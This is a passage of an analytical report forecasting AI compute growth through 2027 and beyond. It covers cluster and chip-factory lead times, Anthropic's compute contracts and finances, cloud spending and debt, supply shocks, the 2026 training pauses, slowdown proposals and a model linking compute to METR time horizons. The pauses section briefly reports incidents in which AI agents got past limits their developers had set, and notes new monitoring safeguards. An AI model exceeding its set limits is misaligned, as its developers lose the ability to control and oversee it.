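| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The lead time rises by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, or roughly a year for each tenfold increase. They estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With longer lead times, they expected it around 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5-fold a year.

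The 2035 date is less certain than the general argument. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding one year per step would delay the cluster by less than two years. Edelman and Ho estimate a five-year delay because each step starts later and takes longer, but they don't give a formula for how these delays add up. Near the end of the essay, they also put the increase in lead time at eight months per step and say it could plausibly be four.

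Edelman and Ho acknowledge other weaknesses. Investors might not need to wait for a released model if better benchmarks could predict its economic value. Companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay to speed up construction, as the United States did with the Manhattan Project. AI and robots might eventually make building faster. But Edelman and Ho left out the time needed to train enough workers, so the slowdown could be larger than they predict.

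The forecasters also thought the leading companies could stay on trend for another one or two years, increasing training compute fivefold a year by moving chips from other work. That period would end between September 2026 and September 2027, so the forecast gives little reason to expect training runs to fall below trend in 2026.

### The lead-time argument after a year

So far, compute has grown faster than Edelman and Ho expected, with spending on it tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. Some lead times also look shorter than they did in 2025, when Edelman and Ho expected Meta's Hyperion site to pass 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects the site to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028. That is still a projection, and Microsoft's experience shows that capacity can arrive late.

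Investors have also waited less for returns before investing than the argument assumes. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by June 2026 and still had about $131 billion of it. The company then raised much more when it went public in November. One reason may be that AI companies now see returns quickly. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, so the company can tell within weeks whether a new model is selling.

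But contracts can divide a large commitment into steps. Under its agreement with Nscale, a data-centre company, Anthropic pays only as capacity arrives. Its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, lets either side leave on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

The argument may have put the slowdown too early. A new leading-edge chip factory, the slowest item in the table to build, is needed only at the largest scale, and TSMC's new factories will add little to output before 2028. OpenAI's plans also imply slower growth in power in 2027. The faster growth in 2026 is evidence that a slowdown hasn't already begun, but one could still come later in the decade.

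### Why a believer in the trend buys less

Amodei described the same problem for buyers. Building or reserving a data centre takes one or two years, so a company has to order compute before it knows what its customers will want. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year, reaching roughly $10 billion by the end of 2025. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027.

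He considered what would happen if Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of compute a year, starting at the end of 2027. The total commitment would be about $5 trillion, because such contracts last about five years. If revenue were only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. The same would be true if revenue grew fivefold instead of tenfold, or if growth came a year late.

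His simplified model of an AI company shows why it makes sense to order less. The company uses half its compute for research and half to serve customers, and every dollar it spends on serving customers brings in $3 of revenue. If it spends $100 billion on compute, it takes in $150 billion of revenue and makes a $50 billion profit.

Suppose such a company now has revenue of $10 billion. It orders $67 billion of compute for next year if it wants to be ready for tenfold growth, or $33 billion for fivefold growth. Assume that if demand exceeds its forecast, it still keeps half of its compute for research and turns customers away.

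| Order | Profit if revenue could grow 10-fold | Profit if it grows 5-fold | Profit if growth comes a year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| $67 billion | $33 billion | –$17 billion | –$57 billion |
| $33 billion | $17 billion | $17 billion | –$23 billion |

A company that places the smaller order misses out on $17 billion of extra profit if demand grows tenfold. If it places the larger order and demand grows only fivefold, it loses $17 billion instead of making $17 billion. If those are the only two possibilities, it should place the larger order only if it is more than two thirds sure of tenfold growth, and it should be surer still if a loss could put it out of business. A company that thinks the trend will probably continue can therefore have good reason to order chips for slower growth.

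An order that is too small is also easier to fix than one that is too large. When demand exceeds its supply, Anthropic rents extra compute for short periods, though it pays more per unit. If it orders too much, it still has to pay many of its long-term suppliers for capacity it doesn't use.

Amodei gave another reason not to spend more, which was that the benefits of research compute rise only with its logarithm. Raising research's share of compute from 50% to 70% would allow a model to be trained with 1.4 times as much. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues estimated, this would cut the model's reducible error by less than 2%. He thought the money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

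Patel objected that if a country of geniuses were one to three years away, Anthropic should want far more compute by 2029, and that its purchases looked more like those of a company expecting to wait ten years. Amodei rejected this. He expected the whole industry to spend trillions of dollars a year on compute by 2028 or 2029, and said nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute by mid-2027 anyway. A company's purchases are weak evidence of what its leaders believe about AI progress, because the risk of bankruptcy would make even a confident company cautious.

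### How Anthropic's bet has turned out

Anthropic's revenue first grew even faster than Amodei had assumed, then slowed. It rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and about $17 billion in the third. The third quarter's 45% growth, if sustained for a year, would multiply revenue by 4.4. That is close to the fivefold growth that Amodei said would bankrupt a company that had bought enough compute for tenfold growth.

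Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO* reports that Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. But only $70.7 billion of that was due in the 12 months after September 2026. Even if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total about $68 billion over a year. Anthropic would then make a loss, since it has other costs, but it has ample cash to cover one such year.

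The later years are riskier. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals with stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the compute, about 1.5 times its annualised revenue in the third quarter. Most of Anthropic's customers could leave long before those deals end. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026) reports that the company had only about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue in June. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* adds that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year.

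### Spending, revenue and debt

The largest cloud companies nearly doubled their capital spending plans in a year. The table compares their 2025 forecasts, from Reporter.gr's *Κύμα δαπανών χωρίς προηγούμενο*, with their 2026 results and plans, from *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026), an article on a German investment website. Microsoft's first figure is for its financial year ending in June 2026.

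| Company | 2025 forecast | Third quarter of 2026 | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $125 billion | $77 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $91–93 billion | $51 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $94 billion or more | $39 billion | $170–175 billion |
| Meta | $70–72 billion | $34 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $380 billion | about $202 billion | $720–745 billion |

Some of this increase pays for higher prices rather than more compute. When Meta raised its 2026 forecast in the spring, Mark Zuckerberg said most of the change came from more expensive components, especially memory, according to InfoCom's *Πάνω από 1 τρισ. δολάρια οι δαπάνες για τεχνητή νοημοσύνη το 2027* (2026).

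Bank of America estimates that the large cloud companies could spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Colette Kress of Nvidia, which has an interest in high forecasts, predicted about $1.3 trillion for the five largest. The bank's figure is about 60% above the four companies' 2026 plans. If spending rises that much and each dollar buys 30% more computing power, purchases of compute would roughly double. That is less than the recent growth of 2.5 times a year, though companies could close some of the gap by spending a larger share on chips, as Microsoft has.

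AI developers earned little in 2025 compared with these sums. OpenAI's revenue was $13.1 billion and its costs were $34 billion, according to reported accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion. But it brought in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The cloud companies can also pay for AI with money from older businesses such as advertising and online retail.

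The cloud companies' profits no longer cover everything they want to build. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. Bank of America's estimate implies that the cloud companies would spend about $163 billion more than they take in in 2027. This shortfall is 14% of their capital spending, so they could still pay for the rest from their own income.

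Debt matters more to companies with weaker finances. In the summer, S&P Global cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). Many data-centre builders borrow against a customer's promise to pay rent. This lets Anthropic use large sites without paying to build them, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin. If lenders lost confidence in Anthropic, its landlords could be the first to run short of money.

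Anthropic has also raised about $118 billion from shareholders, before fees. The company and its founders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in November (Anthropic, 2026), and the company raised $26 billion in a private sale. The buyers in the private sale included Google, Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC, which sell Anthropic compute or help make its chips. Their investment is therefore weaker evidence of confidence in AI than the same sum from investors who don't benefit from Anthropic's spending on compute.

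The public sale is better evidence, because Anthropic priced its shares above the planned range even though the Nasdaq had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors were less generous to companies whose AI spending had no obvious payoff. Meta's shares fell almost 8% in a day in July after it forecast weak sales alongside heavy spending. Wells Fargo analyst Ken Gawrelski told NDTV Profit, in *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*, that investors had shifted their attention from how much companies could spend to what they would earn. Edelman and Ho predicted this behaviour, though it has not yet led to lower spending.

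### Amodei's $10 billion and $100 billion clusters

Amodei's 2024 forecast that clusters would cost more than $10 billion in 2026 proved correct by a wide margin. The hardware for Colossus's second phase had already cost nearly $10 billion by September 2025, and the largest sites of 2026 were several times as big.

The $100 billion cluster that Amodei thought companies were planning for 2027 could arrive around the end of that year if the figure includes electricity and other running costs. Compute costs $10–15 billion per gigawatt a year, so a 2 GW site would cost $100–150 billion over five years. The Cedar Rapids site that Epoch AI expects to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027 could well need that much power. OpenAI's fleet used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, and even if newer chips halve that figure, the site would need almost 2 GW. If Amodei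 meant only the cost of building the cluster, a $100 billion cluster would have to be larger and would probably take longer.

### How to tell if finance is failing

A fall in capital spending alone would not show that money was running out. Microsoft spent less than planned in the third quarter of 2026 because its suppliers were late, while revenue from its Azure cloud business grew 48%. A shortage of money would be a more likely cause if companies cut their spending plans while chips and finished buildings were available to buy.

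GPU rental prices would be a useful early sign of financing trouble. They rose by about 30% in 2026, which suggests that customers wanted more compute than they could get. If prices fell sharply while older chips were still in use, companies that had borrowed to buy GPUs might be unable to repay their loans. Lenders would probably then demand higher interest or refuse to fund new sites. Oracle and the smaller cloud companies would probably show signs of trouble first, as their shares had already been volatile in the autumn when interest rates rose.

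Revenue per dollar of compute is the most useful figure for the AI developers. Anthropic's rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, the compute payments due over the following year would lower the ratio to about $0.96. Anthropic could soon leave its contract with SpaceXAI. If it left without replacing the capacity, it would probably have concluded that it had bought too much.

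## What could interrupt the build-out suddenly?

Losing Taiwan's chip factories is the only sudden shock considered here that could delay AI by several years. The war in Iran disrupted energy and trade in 2026 but had little visible effect on the supply of AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own training, but only for weeks. A law limiting AI development could have a much larger effect than those pauses, but such laws were still only proposals in early December 2026.

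### Losing Taiwan

TSMC's factories in Taiwan do nearly all of the world's leading-edge chip manufacturing and packaging, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). A newsletter by aroko puts Taiwan's share of advanced chips at over 90%. Chips made in Arizona would not fully escape a disruption in Taiwan, because they would still need to be packaged.

Other sites could replace little of this output by the end of 2027, because TSMC's new factories in Arizona and Japan will open too late and Samsung and Intel would first have to adapt the chip designs. SK hynix could keep making memory in South Korea, but AI companies can't use it without processors.

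A war could destroy Taiwan's chip factories or drive away the engineers who run them. An earthquake would probably do less lasting harm, since ports, suppliers and some of the factories would survive. A blockade could stop production without damaging anything. Taiwan imports 97% of its energy and holds about 11 days' supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG), according to aroko. Gas provides 30–40% of the island's electricity, and TSMC uses about 8% of that electricity. If only the gas ran out, the other power plants could still supply TSMC, provided the government cut off enough other users. A full blockade would also stop other fuels and memory chips from Korea from arriving, and finished chips from leaving.

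Chips already in data centres would keep running, so existing AI would remain available. Data centres would also keep gaining capacity for a while, because accelerators enter use roughly three to six months after they are sold.

Suppose chipmakers sell no new AI chips in 2027, then sell as many in 2028 as they would have sold in 2027. The table starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, including about 13 million sold that year, and assumes that sales otherwise grow 2.5-fold each year.

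| End of | Total sold, no interruption | Total sold, one-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 million | 53 million |
| 2027 | 137 million | 53 million |
| 2028 | 345 million | 137 million |

The halt delays the build-out by exactly one year. Recovery could be quicker if memory makers kept working and stockpiled scarce high-bandwidth memory. It could be slower if data-centre builders went bankrupt while they waited for chips.

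If Taiwan's factories were lost, the delay would be much longer. Edelman and Ho estimated that a new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, and ASML already can't meet demand for its lithography machines. Factories elsewhere would keep adding some chips in the meantime, so the world's total compute would still grow, but slowly. Even this loss would not limit compute permanently, because chip designs, lithography machines and experienced manufacturers also exist outside Taiwan.

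Amodei's forecast gives only a rough indication of the odds of a sudden interruption. He gives a 10% chance that powerful AI will take more than ten years, and events such as an invasion of Taiwan account for about half of that. His estimate of the chance of an invasion could be much higher than this 5%, because AI could still arrive within ten years even if a war delayed it by four or five.

### The war in Iran

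The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026. Shipping mostly stopped in the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. This disrupted about a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. Gas prices in Europe and Asia rose by about 70%. On 10 April, two days after the two sides agreed to a ceasefire, Epoch AI concluded that keeping the strait closed for many more months probably wouldn't derail the build-out of AI compute.

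The main reason was that chipmakers can afford expensive energy. TSMC's electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue, and its operating margin is over 50%. Electricity would have to cost more than 15 times as much to wipe out that margin. Epoch AI expected chipmakers to outbid other buyers for helium too, though with less confidence.

Working data centres were also fairly safe. Electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year at American prices, while renting the chip out brings in more than $15,000. Planned data centres were more vulnerable because an energy shock that raised total costs by 10–20% could make some of them unprofitable. Developers could build in the United States instead, where gas prices had stayed stable. World Economic Forum (2026) said the crisis was "re-ranking" the places where AI compute can get fuel and finance.

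The Gulf itself faced the greatest risk. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) reports that Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early March. Iran also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale site under construction for OpenAI. But Epoch AI doubted that the Gulf would ever have hosted more than about 10% of the world's AI data centres. It thought losing Gulf investment might matter more. That investment was tens of billions of dollars a year, while total AI spending might soon exceed $1 trillion.

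Later events mostly support Epoch AI's conclusion. In May, Soliman argued that the strikes had not ended the Gulf's AI plans. In mid-August, The Asia Group, a consultancy, described continuing stress on Asian makers of chips and transformers, but put the largest cloud companies' planned AI spending for 2026 at roughly $725 billion. TSMC then reported a record profit for the third quarter, and Anthropic completed a record public share sale in November.

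The war may still have delayed some data centres, but at most it slowed the build-out slightly, mainly outside the United States. The war also partly tested Taiwan's energy supply. Taiwan had relied on Qatar for about 28% of its LNG, according to aroko, but TSMC kept producing. A blockade would be a much harder test, because it would cut off every supplier at once.

### Export controls

Export controls mainly change who receives AI chips. While chips are scarce, a chip that a Chinese company can't buy will usually go to someone else.

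Smugglers also get around the controls. Epoch AI estimates that they brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total compute, which implies that China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, or a tenth of all those sold worldwide. If all 2 million had gone to buyers elsewhere, those buyers would have had about 11% more compute, or about six weeks of growth at 2.5 times a year.

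Controls on the machines or materials that chip factories need would be more serious, because they could reduce total chip production, which would slow the growth of compute for everyone who depends on those factories.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's 2026 pauses followed incidents in which AI agents got past the limits their developers had set, while Anthropic described its delay as a precaution.

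| Decision | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release | two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks |

None of these decisions stopped all research. In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and product work, according to Fortune (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold after the two-week pause. The September pause ended on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports how long that pause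 lasted.

Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued and would make up for part of the delay. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if its security work had not progressed enough by January.

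These pauses are too short to show up clearly in capability measures. If OpenAI's progress had stopped completely for the 25 days of its two pauses, it would have lost about one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, assuming it normally gains 15 points a year. In six weeks it would lose 1.7 points. Chips also keep arriving during a pause. A company whose compute grows fourfold a year gains about 17% in six weeks, so its delayed training run can be larger than the one it had planned.

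OpenAI's new safeguards could delay scaling more than the pauses themselves. Help Net Security reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute for the inference it covers. If all of a company's work needed 20% more compute, that would set the company back about seven weeks, assuming its compute grows fourfold a year. This would be a one-time delay, because its compute could then keep growing at the same rate.

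Reuters reports that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI could still learn from the unreleased model, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available in November. Anthropic had held back Claude Mythos from February to June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so.

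Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the company had planned to start pretraining or when it actually starts. But the newsletter still argues that there was a delay, because Anthropic's October share prospectus mentioned postponing pretraining by "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

A pause at one company also delays the frontier only until a rival catches up. Suppose the leader is one month ahead and stops for six weeks, while its rival continues at the same speed. The rival reaches the leader's level after a month and then sets the frontier, so the best available AI is one month behind schedule, not six weeks. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such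 small gaps make the pause a serious setback for Anthropic but limit its effect on AI as a whole.

### Proposals to slow everyone down

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of AI models. Amodei argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He thought that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, developers could use the time to make them much safer. If those levels were one year away, gaining another year would require halving the rate of progress. If they were three years away, a 25% reduction would be enough.

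The four largest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They had few ways to put it into practice. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. It warned that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

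Governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House later reached a voluntary accord with leading companies that included outside checks, and arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Neither requires anyone to train models more slowly.

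Amodei made his proposal more specific on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for a law that would include a speed limit on AI's role in building its successors. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model for that purpose. Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait, with an exception for safety work.

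A wait after every model would lower the slope of the trend, which a single pause would not. Suppose a company produces a new generation every four months and needs each one to build the next. A 14-day wait would slow progress by about 10%, a 60-day wait by a third and a 90-day wait by just over 40%. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. But the wait would matter more as AI sped up research. Even if the next model took only a day to build, a 90-day wait would allow no more than about four generations a year.

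OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, recommends limiting how much smarter than people AI can become, then relaxing the limit as safety methods improve. It suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of a model's loss. A loss of 2.3 gives a perplexity of about 10, as if the model were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly after RL, so OpenAI is right to recommend other tests as well. A limit above the level of a Nobel laureate would not prevent Amodei's powerful AI.

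A stricter bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI. If the ban applied below the level of powerful AI and countries enforced it, it would prevent powerful AI even without a technical barrier, though a later government could repeal it.

A law in only one country could also let rivals elsewhere catch up. Chinese models have lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. If Chinese developers kept advancing at the same speed, even a permanent halt in the United States would delay the world's best AI by only about seven months. They might advance more slowly, since they have far fewer chips. Export controls could therefore make an American slowdown last longer, and Amodei wants to keep them while the United States seeks an agreement with China.

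## How long a delay would a shortage of compute cause?

If growth in research compute halved for a year, AI would probably end the year up to six months behind its old trend. A shortage that began in January 2027 would therefore cause only a mild delay by December, but the delay would keep growing until the shortage ended. AI systems that do AI research could make up for some of the missing chips. Evidence from 2026 suggests these systems make chips more productive but can't yet replace them.

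### From chips to time horizons

The six-month figure follows from a model that links METR's time horizons to a company's research compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) describes the model. Research compute covers training and experiments but not serving customers. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons and OpenAI's research compute both grew at roughly constant exponential rates. The researchers estimated OpenAI's compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used and what they cost.

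The model has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C),

where Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. A × C is therefore effective compute, and F is the function that turns it into a time horizon. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the compute a company uses for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments speed up research, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, a company that runs the same experiments every year improves its algorithms by the same amount each year, say from 1 to 2, then 3, then 4. That is a gain of 100% in the first year but only 33% in the third. To keep improving by the same percentage, the company needs more experiments every year. In the long run,

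growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E,

with growth measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. If C and E both grow in line with total research compute, the growth of time horizons is proportional to the growth of that total. Halving one halves the other.

This result depends on several assumptions. One is that F is a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. If returns diminish instead, a shortage would cause a longer delay.

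The model also assumes that compute, not the number of researchers, limits algorithmic research. Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, using an estimate that labour accounts for about two thirds of OpenAI's research input. In this version, if staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

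Another assumption is that companies split their compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions. They could instead shift chips to training, which Epoch AI thought could keep training runs growing for a year or two. Suppose a company doubles training's share of research compute from 10% to 20%, cutting experiments from 90% to 80%. With Whitfill and colleagues' value of 0.95 for λ/β, effective compute eventually rises by almost 80%. That equals less than three months of progress when compute grows fourfold a year, and the company can't keep doubling the share.

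Finally, the proportional rule ignores the time that progress in algorithms takes to respond to slower compute growth. If λ is 1 and compute growth falls to twofold a year, the rate at which algorithms improve takes about seven months to fall halfway to its new level. A shortage in 2027 would therefore slow progress less that year than the rule implies, and some of the slowdown would come in 2028.

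### Halving the growth of compute

Suppose that research compute has been growing fourfold a year while time horizons double every four months, the recent rate. If compute growth falls to twofold a year, compute doubles once a year instead of twice, so the doubling time of the horizon rises from four months to eight.

The table shows how long the time horizon would then take to grow from 16 hours, the lower bound METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, to 167 hours, a working month. That is about 3.4 doublings.

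| Yearly growth of research compute | Doubling time of horizon | 16 to 167 hours | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 4 months | 13.5 months | – |
| 3 times | 5 months | 17 months | 3.5 months |
| 2.5 times | 6 months | 20.5 months | 7 months |
| 2 times | 8 months | 27 months | 13.5 months |
| 1.5 times | 14 months | 46 months | 33 months |

If the leading companies' share of the world's chips stopped rising, they could expect their compute to grow about 2.5-fold a year. If their compute didn't grow at all, the time horizon would keep rising for a while as researchers found better algorithms, but by a smaller percentage each year.

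The table assumes that the slowdown started in March 2026, but it did not. If compute growth halved in January 2027 instead, AI would already have made two thirds of the doublings needed to reach a working month. It would reach that point about four and a half months late, in autumn 2027 instead of spring. It would reach a working year of 2,000 hours about 19 months late, because many more of the doublings would come after the slowdown began.

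### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues tested the first equation on two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size and training compute but use nearly the same methods, so A stays fixed. If F is a power law, a chart of log time horizon against log compute should show a straight line for each family, with the same slope.

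They estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does. Together, these gave 30 data points. After allowing each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, one shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

The line levelled off somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters fell as the models grew. The researchers adjusted for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, which raised R² to 0.949. They estimated that, without any improvement in algorithms, ten times the training compute made the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

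They describe the results as consistent with the theory but not decisive, because they cover only two families and show some signs of diminishing returns. The experiment also doesn't test the second equation, because it deliberately holds algorithms fixed. So there is fairly good evidence that compute lengthens time horizons, but it is still an assumption that algorithms can't improve quickly without more compute.

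Recent progress also fits the theory less well. In the data to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. But the horizon has recently been doubling every four months, which is eightfold growth a year, while the leading companies' compute has grown about fourfold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, the horizon is therefore growing about 1.5 times as fast as compute, although the theory implies that this ratio should stay constant.

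Reinforcement learning (RL) may explain the change, because companies got large gains from it while it still used only a small part of their compute. If those gains are running out, time horizons could grow more slowly even without a chip shortage, and a shortage of compute would not explain the whole slowdown.

### Why the published delays are so long

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's forecasts of its spending on compute up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute would keep growing at the 2029–30 rate after 2030, and that the amount of compute each dollar buys would grow at its historical rate.

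| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% success, if returns diminish | 7 years |

A compute shortage, like any lasting slowdown, delays harder milestones more, and completing tasks of a given length is a harder milestone at 80% success than at 50%. If returns diminish, every milestone takes more compute, so more of the progress toward it happens during the slow period.

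None of these delays implies that AI will be behind schedule in 2027. In OpenAI's projection, compute keeps growing at close to its old rate until about 2028. The trend used for comparison is also out of date. On that trend, AI would be able to do one-month tasks in 2029, but with the four-month doubling time it would reach that milestone in spring 2027. If it does so before compute growth slows, the slowdown won't delay it.

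OpenAI's plans have also grown since the projection. Even the low end of its plans for 2027, 10 GW, would cost at least $100 billion a year at Amodei's rough price of $10–15 billion per gigawatt.

If OpenAI reached 12 GW by the end of 2027 and its computing capacity kept growing a third faster than its power, as it did up to 2025, that capacity would grow about 3.3-fold a year. Under the model, OpenAI would then be about three months behind a trend of fourfold growth a year by the end of 2027. The longer lead times that Edelman and Ho described could cause a larger delay later, when companies need new chip factories as well as new data centres.

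### How fast do algorithms improve?

A shortage would cause less delay if most progress came from better algorithms, but estimates of how much algorithms contribute vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these estimates. The table adds the estimate from the time-horizon model.

| What the estimate covers | Gain in efficiency per year |
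|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times |
| Pretraining at the size of leading models | 2.5 times |
| Training to the loss of GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 | 2.6 times (700 times in all) |
| Pretraining of language models, 2024 estimate | 3 times |
| All training, inferred from time horizons | 3.5 times |
| All training, 2026 estimate | 10 times |

The estimates differ partly because the last two include gains from RL and other later training. Individual estimates are also uncertain. The 95% interval for the one based on time horizons runs from 1.9 to 37 times a year.

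If training compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms provide between 23% and 62% of the growth in effective compute, depending on the estimate. That share would remain if training compute stopped growing but algorithms somehow kept improving at the same rate.

Algorithms might not keep improving at that rate, even if researchers had plenty of chips for experiments. The first two rows of the table suggest that new methods help large models more than small ones. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a better algorithm is useless until a company has enough compute to benefit from it. A shortage would then slow progress in two ways, by preventing larger training runs and by reducing the benefit of some new methods.

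A more hopeful explanation for the same pattern is that researchers may have focused on methods for larger models because they expected to have more compute every year. If they knew that compute would stop growing, they might look for methods that suit the chips they already have.

### Could AI researchers replace the missing chips?

The strongest objection to the time-horizon model is that AI could speed up algorithmic research without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assuming, in their second equation, that only compute for experiments improves algorithms. They say their forecasts hold only until AI research accelerates sharply on existing hardware, if it ever does.

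In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AI could improve its own algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware, which he calls a software intelligence explosion. He put the chance of one that increases effective compute by at least 5 orders of magnitude in under a year at 10–40%. Aschenbrenner expected a gain of 5 orders of magnitude from chips and algorithms together between GPT-4 and the end of 2027.

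The sceptics' reply is that researchers can't work out which methods will succeed just by thinking. They have to run experiments, which need chips, and they need more of them as good ideas become harder to find. Economists can express this with a formula normally used for workers and machines:

S = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

S is the speed of algorithmic progress, K is compute and L is research labour, human or AI. All three start at 1. The value of ρ sets how easily labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, progress has a maximum speed, however many AI researchers a company adds. The table shows the speed when compute stays fixed.

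| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times as fast | 2 times | 2 times |
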